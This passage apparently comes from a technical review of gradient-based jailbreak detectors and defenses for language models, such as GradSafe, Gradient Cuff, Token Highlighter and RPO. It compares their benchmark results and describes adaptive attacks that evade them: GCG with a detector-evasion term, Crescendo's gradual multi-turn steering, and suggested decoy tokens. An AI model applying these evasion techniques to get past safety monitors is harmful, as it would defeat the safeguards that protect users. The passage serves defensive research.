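The table compares the two detectors by F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. WildJailbreak is a collection of jailbreaks, from which Padakandla and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts that use persuasion. WordGame disguises a harmful request by replacing its key words with harmless ones. The first two rows are for Llama-2 and the last two for Llama-3.

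| Prompts | GradSafe | SafeQuant | SafeQuant with randomly chosen connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| XSTest | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| WordGame | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The comparison favors SafeQuant because its classifier was trained on 80% of the WildJailbreak and WordGame prompts, while GradSafe used its four examples. GradSafe-Adapt, which also learns from labeled prompts, would have been a fairer comparison. Its F1 score on ToxicChat was 0.725, still well below SafeQuant's 0.85. On WildJailbreak, connections chosen at random worked almost as well as those with the largest gradients, so most of the gain there probably came from training the classifier.

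Padakandla and colleagues also trained SafeQuant on five categories of harm and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy was between 86% and 97%. However, all the prompts used the same WordGame template, so the test measured how well SafeQuant handles new subjects but didn't measure how well it handles new kinds of attack.

In a comparison with SafeQuant, GradSafe interfered with ordinary use of Llama-3. It lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, from 54.1% to 42.6%, while SafeQuant left it at 54.1%. If blocked questions were counted as wrong answers, GradSafe blocked about a fifth of the questions that the model would have answered correctly.

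### Controlling the first words of the reply

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) keeps GradSafe's cosine score but calculates it twice, once with the reply "Sure" and once with "Sorry". The detector flags a prompt only if each score exceeds its own threshold. It uses ten harmful and ten harmless reference prompts.

When the detector flags a prompt, the system writes the first one or two tokens of a refusal itself, then lets the model continue. This is the reverse of GCG, an attack designed to force a compliant opening. Because the opening is fixed, random sampling can't produce a compliant first word for a flagged prompt. The method doesn't stop harmful prompts that the detector misses, and it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply will be a refusal.

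Chiniya and colleagues reported 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe at similar recall, but this holds only for XSTest. Their false positive figures are shares of all prompts, so the table below converts them to shares of harmless prompts.

| | GradSafe: recall | False positive rate | Gradient-Controlled Decoding: recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 66.4% | 1.7% | 72.7% | 2.7% |
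| XSTest | 95.0% | 12.8% | 91.0% | 6.0% |

On ToxicChat, which is closer to real use, the new detector caught more harmful prompts but also flagged more harmless ones. Requiring a second high score can't add flags by itself, so the increase must come from another change, such as different thresholds or the larger set of reference prompts.

A third test used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, which no one had adapted to the detector. The models refused 99.5% of them with no defense, and 0.19% got through with the defense in place. Chiniya and colleagues nevertheless described the result as evidence of robustness "under adaptive adversarial conditions".

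The system added 13 to 18 milliseconds to the time before the first word of a reply, which was 80 to 101 milliseconds without it. This is surprisingly fast for two gradient calculations, because a full backward pass normally takes longer than the forward pass that produces the first word. The paper doesn't explain how the added time could be so short.

### GradSafe in conversations

All of these tests used single prompts. In a conversation, a user can spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks harmful alone. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GradSafe can detect such requests. Minghong Fang worked on both this paper and the original GradSafe.

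They left GradSafe's scoring method unchanged and applied it to a sliding window of user messages. With a window of three, for example, the detector scores messages 1 to 3 together, then 2 to 4, and so on. The highest window score becomes the conversation's score. They also tried scoring each message separately and scoring all the user's messages together. They left out the model's replies because the detector was meant to stop a harmful reply before the model generated it.

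The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. Sheta and colleagues compared them with two sets of harmless conversations:

- 183 synthetic conversations, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about everyday subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. Most had only two user messages.
- 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, chosen to match the attacks in length.

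The protected model was Llama 3.1 8B. Each method's threshold was the one that gave the best F1 score on the synthetic conversations, and it was left unchanged for the real ones.

| Messages scored together | Harmless conversations | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| Three | Real | 0.76 | 90.9% |
| All | Synthetic | 0.98 | 15.3% |
| All | Real | 0.74 | 90.7% |

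A developer who tested the detector only on synthetic conversations would have thought it nearly perfect, then found that it blocked nine in ten real users. Blocking that many users makes the threshold useless, even before accounting for how rare attacks are.

The difference in length explains some of the gap, because a longer conversation has more windows and so more chances for one of them to score high. But scoring all the messages together produces only one score per conversation, and the false positive rate was just as high. Some of the WildChat conversations also contained jailbreak templates or role-play meant to test the model's safety. Sheta and colleagues kept these as normal traffic, which probably made the detector look somewhat worse than it was. The main reason for the gap seems to be that real users write about emotional, political and technical subjects in ways that can resemble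 an attack.

### Gradient dilution

More context might be expected to help with an attack spread over several messages, but on Llama 3.1 it made detection worse.

| Messages scored together | AUROC on real conversations | Attacks caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 51% |
| Two | 0.79 | 42% |
| Three | 0.76 | 40% |
| Seven | 0.74 | – |
| All | 0.74 | 32% |

Sheta and colleagues attribute this to gradient dilution. GradSafe computes one gradient for all the text in the window, so harmless messages affect its direction as well. Suppose the reference direction is (1, 0) and a harmful message alone has the gradient (2, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.89. If three harmless messages each add (0, 1), the gradient becomes (2, 4) and the cosine falls to 0.45. The harmful message still contributes as much as before, but it now accounts for less of the total. (The numbers are invented,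 and gradients of joined messages don't simply add up, but the effect is similar.)

Dilution should be worst in long conversations, and the results fit this. In conversations with at least seven user messages, scoring one or two messages at a time gave an AUROC of 0.86, while scoring them all together gave 0.74. Separate scoring also worked best for each of the six attack types with enough examples to compare. Its AUROC was higher for planted instructions (0.90) than for direct harmful requests (0.76).

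Sheta and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the effect of harmless text. They subtracted the score of the surrounding conversation, removed gradient directions common in harmless conversations, and built a new reference from multi-message attacks. All three did worse than the unmodified three-message window, apparently because harmful and harmless conversations share much of the same gradient.

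Sheta and colleagues got different results when they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.59, even with a new reference and new weights selected for this model. Scoring all the messages together worked slightly better than scoring any shorter window. Dilution therefore can't be a general rule about gradient detectors, since there was little signal to dilute on Qwen.

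### Crescendo

Human-written attacks often contain at least one message that GradSafe can detect. Crescendo, an automated attack, avoids this by starting with a harmless question and gradually steering the conversation toward its goal. When Sheta and colleagues ran it with 200 harmful goals, it succeeded 149 times. The other 51 runs stopped because a prompt exceeded the system's length limit.

When GradSafe scored one message at a time, its AUROC for separating the 149 successful attacks from the same real conversations was 0.50, the same as guessing. With a window of three messages it was 0.31, so the attacks usually scored lower than the real conversations. Flagging low scores instead would miss the human-written attacks, which score high.

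The successful Crescendo conversations use neutral, formal language, often framed as questions about history, fiction or policy. The harmful material appears mostly in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't see. Llama Guard 3, limited to the same user messages, did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.15 for a window of three. It might do much better if it could read the replies, as its designers intended, but by then the model would already have written the harmful text.

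Crescendo evaded GradSafe even though it wasn't designed to, and Sheta and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack on the gradient score. They assumed an attacker who might suspect that a detector exists but doesn't know its reference direction or threshold. They note that an attacker who knew the direction could in principle steer a conversation to lower the score, but would also have to keep the conversation coherent and get the harmful answer.

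### An attack on the gradient score

Zhang and colleagues did run an adaptive attack on GradSafe, using single prompts. GradSafe was one of the four earlier detectors in their white-box test. They added GradSafe's own score to GCG's loss:

L_evasion = average over the selected slices of cos(gradient of the prompt, reference)

GradSafe computes its score from gradients, so finding how the score changes with the prompt requires taking the gradient of a gradient. This adds computation, but the score is still smooth enough for gradient-based search.

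| Model | Attack jailbreaks the model | GradSafe catches it | Estimated share that do both: jailbreak and evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 57% | 12% | 50% |
| Vicuna | 81% | 0% | 81% |

At this threshold, GradSafe wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary instructions. With a similar threshold, it had caught 71% of ordinary GCG attacks on Llama-2, so adapting the attack removed most of GradSafe's protection. The evasion term had a weight of only 0.05 in the combined loss. The Vicuna result is weaker evidence, because GradSafe already did poorly on that model against attacks not designed to evade it.

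No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on GradCoo, SafeQuant or Gradient-Controlled Decoding. When Padakandla and colleagues tested SafeQuant against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, the attacks succeeded at most 5.9% of the time, but their paper doesn't describe any attempt to lower SafeQuant's score. Zhang and colleagues list SafeQuant as vulnerable to adaptive attacks but didn't attack it themselves.

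GradCoo's score is as smooth as GradSafe's, so an attacker could try the same kind of attack on it directly. SafeQuant's marking and clustering steps have no useful gradient, but an attacker could approximate them or use a search that needs only the detector's output. The two thresholds in Gradient-Controlled Decoding may make evasion easier, because the detector flags a prompt only when both scores are high and an attacker needs to lower just one of them.

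## Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter: gradients of refusal and compliance

GradSafe compares the direction of a prompt's gradient with the gradients of example harmful prompts. Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter, both by another team, use only the size of a gradient, so they need no harmful examples. Gradient Cuff tests how easily small changes to a prompt turn an answer into a refusal, and rejects the prompt if the effect is large. Token Highlighter finds the tokens that do most to make the model comply and weakens them before the model answers.

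### How Gradient Cuff scores a prompt

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a harmful prompt on one try and refuse it on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, defined the refusal loss of a prompt x as the probability that the model does not refuse it:

φ(x) = 1 − p(refusal | x)

The detector estimates this by sampling N replies and looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot":

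f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N

The first check rejects the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5, which means that the model refused more than half the time.

The second check applies to prompts that the model usually answers. Hu and colleagues found that the refusal loss changes more steeply around jailbreaks than around harmless prompts. A slight change to a jailbreak can make the model refuse it, while a harmless prompt still gets an answer after such a change.

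A backward pass can't measure this steepness, because searching a reply for set phrases has no useful derivative. The detector estimates it from random changes instead. It draws P random vectors u₁ to u_P, adds a small multiple μ of one of them to the numbers that represent every token, and samples N new replies. After doing this for each vector, it combines the results:

g(x) = Σ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

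If the length of g(x), its norm, is above a threshold, the detector rejects the prompt.

In the main tests, N and P were both 10 and μ was 0.02. The detector needs 10 replies to the original prompt and 10 to each of the 10 noisy copies, so a full check takes N × (P + 1) = 110 model calls. A prompt that fails the first check takes only 10. This saves little in ordinary use, because most harmless prompts pass the first check and need all 110.

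### What the gradient norm measures

Llama-2 and Vicuna represent each token with 4,096 numbers, and ten random directions cover very little of a space that large. The result is a crude estimate of the gradient, but its norm has a simple meaning. Random vectors of this size are each about 64 long and nearly at right angles to one another. The norms that Hu and colleagues report fit an average over the ten directions, not the sum in their formula, which gives

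‖g(x)‖ ≈ 64 / (10 × 0.02) · √(Δ₁² + … + Δ₁₀²) = 320 · √(Δ₁² + … + Δ₁₀²)

where Δᵢ is the change in the share of answered tries for noisy copy i.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model answers a jailbreak 9 times out of 10. When noise is added to ten copies of the prompt, the model still answers five of them 9 times out of 10 but answers the other five only 2 times out of 10. The answer rate changes by 0 for the first five copies and by −0.7 for the other five, so the gradient norm is about 500. A harmless prompt that the model always answers, with or without noise, has a norm of 0.

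The norm is highest, at about 1,012, when the model always answers the original and always refuses the noisy copies. The median norm of the GCG prompts that Hu and colleagues measured on Llama-2 was 1,013. Many GCG suffixes therefore seem to stop working when the defender adds a little noise, a weakness that the odds test for images also used.

Hu and colleagues used harmless prompts to set a separate threshold for each model, 429 for Llama-2 and 131 for Vicuna. Vicuna's threshold is low enough that a prompt is rejected if the model refuses one noisy copy five more times out of ten than the original prompt. On Llama-2, rejection takes about as much change as two copies going from always answered to always refused. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another. In their comparison of detectors, Zhang and colleagues list a fixed threshold of 100 for Gradient Cuff. This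 is lower than both original thresholds, so it would reject more harmless prompts.

Chance also affects the norm, because each share comes from only ten replies. If a model refuses a borderline prompt 30% of the time and adding noise doesn't change that rate, chance alone would give a norm of about 200. That is above Vicuna's threshold, so the second check may also reject harmless prompts that the model only sometimes refuses.

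### Results against six attacks

Hu and colleagues made jailbreaks from 100 harmful requests in AdvBench. They used GCG, PAIR, TAP and the template version of AutoDAN. They also disguised the requests in two simple ways, by encoding them in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and by translating them into German, French, Swedish or Chinese.

The table shows the share of prompts refused, whether by the model itself or by the defense. Without a defense, Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks. Llama Guard 2 is a newer version of the safety classifier that Xie and colleagues compared with GradSafe.

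| Prompts | Llama-2: Gradient Cuff | Llama-2: perplexity filter | Llama-2: Llama Guard 2 | Vicuna: Gradient Cuff | Vicuna: perplexity filter | Vicuna: Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 100% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 100% | 73.0% |
| AutoDAN, template version | 84.2% | 82.6% | 96.0% | 49.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 73.6% | 78.0% | 69.4% | 24.4% | 73.0% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 57.0% | 18.0% | 88.0% |
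| Base64 | 80.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 100% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Translation | 94.6% | 86.8% | 98.0% | 81.1% | 53.6% | 97.5% |
| Average of the six | 88.3% | 73.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% | 40.1% | 77.3% |
| Harmless prompts | 2.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 4.0% |

Gradient Cuff did much better than the perplexity filter on Vicuna, where the model refused few attacks. Its advantage over Llama Guard 2 depends on the Base64 attack. Without it, the two are about equal on Llama-2, at 90%, and Llama Guard 2 leads on Vicuna, 83% to 69%. A developer could decode Base64 before running a classifier, which would take far less compute than Gradient Cuff's 110 model calls.

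Counting refusal phrases also made the undefended model look more dangerous than it was. By that measure, 76.7% of the attacks on Vicuna succeeded with no defense and 25.7% with Gradient Cuff. When GPT-4 judged the replies, the rates were 46.4% and 13.0%, so the defense still prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Most of the benefit on Vicuna came from the second check, which uses the gradient. With only the first check, the system refused 29.6% of the attacks, barely more than Vicuna did alone. Adding the second check raised the refusal rate to 74.3%. On Llama-2, it raised the rate from 69.8% to 88.3%.

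The results for fluent jailbreaks depend heavily on the threshold. For another comparison, Hu and colleagues set a slightly stricter limit on false positives. On Vicuna, the refusal rate then fell from 3.4% to 2.6% for harmless prompts and from 49.2% to 24.0% for AutoDAN. The false positive rates are also uncertain because they come from 100 harmless prompts. Hu and colleagues removed toxic, incomplete and non-instruction messages from the collection, but real users send all of these, so the rate in a real service could be higher.

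### Delay and memory

Hu and colleagues measured the overhead of three defenses on Vicuna. One of them, SmoothLLM, makes many copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and combines the model's responses.

| Defense | Time per prompt | GPU memory | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 s | 26.1 GB | 23.3% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 0.44 s | 26.1 GB | 40.1% | 5.8% |
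| SmoothLLM | 4.24 s | 42.8 GB | 41.3% | 0% |
| Gradient Cuff | 4.59 s | 42.4 GB | 74.3% | 3.4% |

Gradient Cuff makes 110 model calls but takes only about 11 times as long as the undefended model, because a GPU can process many copies of a prompt at once. Doing so uses extra memory and GPU capacity that could otherwise serve other people.

A developer could reduce computation by sampling fewer replies. In tests, going from 10 calls to 40 raised the share of attacks refused by 13.7 percentage points when the extra calls went to new noisy copies, but by only 2.6 points when they went to more replies per copy. GradSafe avoids repeated sampling because it needs only one backward pass per prompt.

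### Adaptive attacks on Gradient Cuff

Hu and colleagues adapted three of the attacks to Gradient Cuff. For PAIR and TAP, which needed only the system's replies, the language model that writes the jailbreaks received the detector's rejections as refusals, so it could reword the prompt and try again. For GCG, the attacker had full access and searched for a suffix that would produce a compliant opening both with and without random noise. Such a suffix should lower the gradient norm.

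| Attack | Llama-2: original | Llama-2: adapted | Vicuna: original | Vicuna: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.0% refused | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | 95.0% refused | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| GCG | 98.8% refused | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

The adapted GCG lowered the gradient norm, but not enough to evade detection. On Vicuna, the median fell from 876 to 636, still far above the threshold of 131. Hu and colleagues explain that a suffix that must work on the original prompt and all its noisy copies is much harder to find.

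These results are only weak evidence that Gradient Cuff resists an attacker with full access. On Vicuna, PAIR gained far more from adapting than GCG did, although GCG had the weights and the details of the detector. This suggests that GCG's gradient search may have been failing, as has happened with image defenses. The odds test, for example, mostly withstood an attack averaged over noisy copies until Tramèr and colleagues found a better objective.

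Gradient Cuff also depends on jailbreaks being fragile. If the model answers a prompt every time, with or without noise, the estimated gradient norm is 0, however harmful the prompt is. The model may answer fluent jailbreaks more consistently than prompts with GCG suffixes, and an attacker can find reliable ones by trial and error.

### How Token Highlighter weakens a prompt

The same team's second defense is the most direct use of saliency on text. Token Highlighter, which Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, describe, doesn't reject anything. It changes the prompt and lets the model decide whether to refuse:

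1. Compute the affirmation loss for the reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this."
2. Run a backward pass and measure the size of the gradient at each token.
3. Select the tokens with the largest gradients. The fraction selected is α, which was 0.25 in the main tests.
4. Multiply the numbers that represent each selected token by β, a factor between 0 and 1, and leave the other tokens unchanged.
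5. Have the model answer the altered prompt.

In symbols, the influence of token i is

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇_{xᵢ} log p(y | x)‖

where xᵢ is the list of numbers for the token and y is the compliant reply. Hu and colleagues call the fourth step soft removal. With β at 0, it would erase the selected tokens' content completely, which earlier work had found to harm answers to ordinary prompts.

The example below adds two suffix tokens to the earlier prompt about picking a lock. The gradient sizes are again invented.

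| Token | How | do | I | pick | a | lock | suffix 1 | suffix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Multiplied by | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A quarter of eight tokens is two, so the defense selects the two suffix tokens. With β at 0.5, a suffix token represented by (0.8, −0.4) becomes (0.4, −0.2). The request is unchanged, and the model can recognize it and refuse.

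Suppose the attacker replaces the suffix with the ordinary words "at home", whose gradients are 0.3 and 0.2. The two most salient tokens are now "lock" and "pick", so the defense weakens the words that state what the user wants. The model may then give a vague or confused answer instead of refusing.

### Attack success and lost quality

An extended version of the paper, *Token Highlighter* (2024), gives the results for each attack. It replaces the two disguises from the Gradient Cuff tests with the AIM and Many-shot attacks. AIM is a human-written role-play template. Many-shot puts 32 invented exchanges before the request, each showing an assistant agreeing to do something harmful. In these tests, the exchanges also contained GCG suffixes.

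The table shows attack success on Vicuna, as judged by Llama Guard 2. "Random tokens" is a control that applies soft removal to randomly chosen tokens. The last column is the share of 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval for which GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

| Defense | GCG | AutoDAN, template version | PAIR | TAP | Many-shot | AIM | Average | Answers preferred |
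|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 89% | 48% | 63% | 66% | 85% | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Token Highlighter | 14% | 1% | 27% | 38% | 0% | 5% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Random tokens | 49% | 72% | 50% | 55% | 29% | 75% | 55.0% | 74.3% |
| Gradient Cuff | 19% | 50% | 26% | 39% | 28% | 83% | 40.8% | 73.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 89% | 48% | 63% | 66% | 85% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

Token Highlighter lowered the average attack success rate from 73.0% to 14.2% and the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.4 percentage points. A defense that summarizes the prompt many times and combines the model's responses lowered the attack success rate slightly more, to 13.2%, but its AlpacaEval win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was only 30.1%.

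The comparison with Gradient Cuff is less certain. The main text of both versions gives Gradient Cuff's average attack success rate as 24.3%, but the results for the six attacks average 40.8%. The test also used 50 model calls per prompt for Gradient Cuff instead of the original 110, and the listed noise setting is 0.25 instead of 0.02. Gradient Cuff might have done better with its original settings.

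Llama-2 was already hard to jailbreak, and the average attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 1.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from GCG, whose success rate fell from 50% to 1%. Weakening random tokens lowered it to 3%, so targeting salient tokens made little difference against GCG here. The GCG suffixes seem to have been so fragile that weakening almost any part of the prompt stopped them.

### How much to shrink the tokens

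Hu and colleagues used a β of 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama-2. The results for Vicuna change sharply with this setting.

| Fraction of tokens selected (α) | Shrinking factor (β) | Average attack success | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 59.7% | 77.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 8.0% | 58.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 33.5% | 73.3% |
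| 0.75 | 0.3 | 9.7% | 46.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 21.0% | 69.1% |

Halving the embeddings of a quarter of the tokens did not lower the AlpacaEval score, but attacks still succeeded 59.7% of the time. Only settings that also made ordinary answers worse gave protection. Raising the scaling factor β from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the AIM jailbreak's success rate from 5% to 85%, the same as with no defense. A developer would have to tune β separately for each model, and an attack missing from the tuning set might need a lower value.

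*Attention Slipping* (2025) compared its own defense with Token Highlighter, for which it tried shrinking factors of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. It chose 0.5 for all four of its models because that brought Token Highlighter's attack success rate closest to that of its own defense. This made the two defenses easier to compare on other measures, but it doesn't show how well Token Highlighter would do with heavier shrinking.

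The wording of the compliant reply hardly affected average attack success on Vicuna, which stayed between 14.2% and 14.5% across three phrases. Adding a system prompt that reminds the model to be responsible lowered attack success to 2.3%, but also lowered the share of preferred answers to 53.6%.

### Adaptive attacks on Token Highlighter

Hu and colleagues also attacked the defense with adapted versions of GCG and TAP. The adapted GCG had full access and chose tokens by the loss after soft removal, so it searched for suffixes that would still work when weakened. The adapted TAP rewrote its prompts based on the protected model's replies. These adaptations raised GCG's success rate by about 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on Llama-2, and TAP's by 4 on Vicuna and 1 on Llama-2.

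On Vicuna, that would bring GCG to about 24% and TAP to about 42%. The increases are small, but neither attack had a term aimed at the saliency ranking. Token Highlighter weakens a fixed fraction of the tokens, so an attacker could try adding decoys, harmless tokens with large gradients that take up that fraction. Attackers have manipulated saliency maps in images, but token swaps give less precise control than pixel changes, so decoys might be harder to make in text.

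The tests also left out AIM and the template version of AutoDAN, the two attacks whose success Token Highlighter had reduced most. An attacker who rewrote those templates to target the protected model might regain much of that success, since AIM succeeded against a slightly weaker setting of the defense.

### Which tokens have high saliency

Token Highlighter can separate an attack from the request only if the attack's tokens have the largest gradients. In the three GCG examples that *Token Highlighter* shows, all the selected tokens were in the suffix. In three TAP examples, the selected tokens included parts of the role-play and instructions to begin with a compliant phrase.

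Token Highlighter always selects a quarter of the tokens, even in prompts that contain no attack, so a highlighted token is not evidence of one. In harmless questions and plain harmful requests, the selected tokens were mostly words and punctuation that mark a question or command, such as "How", "Please" and the question mark. These tokens affect whether the model starts with "Sure", but they don't indicate whether the request is harmful. Hu and colleagues suggest using the highlights to explain refusals to users, but highlighting tokens like these would not help much.

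IBM's software demonstration, *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, gives scores for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. For a harmful request with a GCG suffix, the five highest-scoring words were all in the suffix, with scores from 10.2 down to 5.6. The next word, at 4.7, was part of the request, and several others scored only slightly lower. The two words that named the harm scored lowest, at 2.2 and 2.0. Selecting the top quarter of the words would have worked well on this prompt, although the gap between the suffix and the request was small.

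When the software scored phrases instead of words, the order was less clear. The second half of the suffix ranked first (1.87), but the verb that opened the request (1.64) ranked above the first half of the suffix (1.52). The ranking therefore depends partly on how the defender divides the text.

### Jailbreaks spread over a whole prompt

A fluent jailbreak may have no separate part to remove. IBM also scored a three-sentence prompt that placed a harmful request in a role-play. The sentence with the request had the highest saliency, at 0.32, while the two that set up the role-play to get around the model's training scored 0.21 and 0.18.

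The attack results partly fit this. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the whole request in fluent language, kept the highest success rates against Token Highlighter on Vicuna, at 27% and 38%. But choosing tokens by saliency worked much better than choosing them at random, which left PAIR at 50% and TAP at 55%. So the gradient carries some information about these prompts, even if it doesn't isolate the attack.

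The AIM and AutoDAN templates are also long and mostly fluent, yet their success rates fell to 5% and 1%. Soft removal of random tokens left the rates at 75% and 72%, so the choice of tokens mattered. The amount of shrinking mattered just as much. A quarter of a long template is dozens of tokens, and weakening them that heavily may garble the prompt. The judge would count a confused, harmless reply as a failed attack, so a low success rate doesn't always mean the model recognized the request and refused it.

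Gradient Cuff doesn't need to find the attack within the prompt, because it adds the same noise to every token. It still had trouble with fluent templates. In the Token Highlighter tests, the AIM template succeeded 83% of the time against Gradient Cuff, compared with 85% when there was no defense. A template that works under many different wordings can also work when a little noise is added.

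## Robust Prompt Optimization: protective text written by an attack algorithm

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adds 20 tokens after a prompt and leaves the prompt itself unchanged, whereas Token Highlighter weakens parts of it. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, found those tokens with the kind of search that GCG uses to write harmful suffixes, but with the opposite goal. A developer runs the search once and adds the same suffix to every user's prompt.

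### How the search finds a protective suffix

GCG lowers the affirmation loss. RPO lowers a refusal loss, the negative log probability that the model refuses:

L_safe(x) = −log p(refusal | x)

A safety-trained model already refuses most plain harmful requests, so the suffix has to work when someone has added a jailbreak. For a suffix s and a set A of jailbroken versions of a request, RPO's aim is

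min over s of L_safe(x* + s), where x* = argmin over x in A of L_attack(x + s)

The inner search looks for the jailbreak most likely to get a compliant answer despite the suffix. The outer search looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to refuse that jailbreak. Both searches lower a loss, but making compliance more likely tends to make refusal less likely, so their goals conflict. Zhou and colleagues therefore call this a minimax objective, like the one in adversarial training.

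The search for a suffix has four steps:

1. Take 25 harmful requests and add the current suffix to each.
2. Apply three kinds of jailbreak (GCG, PAIR and handwritten templates) and keep, for each request, the one with the lowest affirmation loss.
3. Improve the suffix with one round of GCG's token search, aimed at the refusal loss and testing 64 candidates.
4. Repeat step 3 for 500 rounds, returning to step 2 every 50 rounds to generate new GCG and PAIR jailbreaks against the improved suffix.

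Suppose that three jailbreaks of one request have affirmation losses of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.2. The search keeps the third, for which the model refuses only 10% of the time, a refusal loss of 2.3. After 50 rounds of token swaps, the model refuses it half the time, and the loss is 0.7. The first jailbreak may now have the lowest affirmation loss, in which case the search works on that one next. (These numbers are invented.)

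### Results in 2024

Zhou and colleagues optimized the suffix on Llama-2 and also used it on other models. The table shows attack success without and with the suffix. The first three rows are from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviors, and the last is from HarmBench.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 82% → 16% | 4% → 0% | 76% → 6% | 50% → 6% |
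| GCG | 58% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| Handwritten templates | 79% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Average of six attacks, HarmBench | 48.0% → 29.6% | 9.7% → 3.2% | 27.2% → 18.5% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

The suffix was much less effective on HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to new attacks and new kinds of request, but the gap also appeared with PAIR, which was not a new attack. On GPT-4, the suffix cut PAIR's success from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench. The choice of requests therefore seems to have mattered a great deal.

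Optimizing the protective suffix took about an eighth of the computation needed for a GCG suffix. The suffix probably strengthens a tendency to refuse that the model already has. It worked poorly against handwritten templates on Vicuna, which had little safety training. It also lowered Vicuna's score for answering ordinary questions from 6.57 to 5.96 out of 10, though GPT-4's score hardly changed. With short prompts, the model sometimes mentioned the suffix in its reply.

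Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who could optimize against the suffix. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. Both attacks stayed at 0% on Llama-2, where neither had exceeded 4% without a defense. They suggested that jailbreaks might be an easier problem than adversarial images.

The theory in Robust Prompt Optimization offers little support for this. It shows that the suffix cannot increase the success of the attacks used to optimize it. For unknown attacks, the paper says that protection may weaken if the new attacker is stronger, but its formula gives a better guarantee the more often the new attacker is stronger.

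### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, developed a similar method at about the same time. It puts 15 protective tokens before the prompt and alternates between improving an attack suffix and improving this prefix. The loss for the prefix has a second term that keeps ordinary answers intact:

L = α·L(usual answer | ordinary question) + (1 − α)·L(refusal | attacked request)

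A smaller α gives more protection and worse ordinary answers.

On Vicuna-7B, four attacks succeeded 74.5% of the time on average with no defense and 2.3% with the prefix. Against white-box attackers, who had the model's weights and knew the defense, the average rose to 24.8%. Mo and colleagues still counted this as reliable robustness. They regard full resistance to white-box attackers as an ideal and argue that defenders should aim to stop attackers who can't see the weights or the details of the defense.

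Two newer gradient attacks got past both methods. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that they succeeded 60% and 80% of the time against Prompt Adversarial Tuning, and 86% and 92% of the time against RPO. Against RPO they needed an average of 133 and 71 rounds, while the GCG attack that Zhou and colleagues ran had failed after 500. GCG probably failed more because its search was weak than because the RPO suffix was strong.

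### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

RPO was also one of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked in October 2025. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All their attacks follow the same loop: propose some inputs, score them, select the best, and use the results to propose better ones. Four kinds of attacker ran this loop:

- **Gradients:** GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used only against RPO.
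- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model proposes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, five times per session. Training on the results of many sessions makes it better at attacking that defense.
- **Search:** an evolutionary algorithm keeps a varied pool of attacks, and a language model rewrites the promising ones. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10. The attacker can make up to 800 queries.
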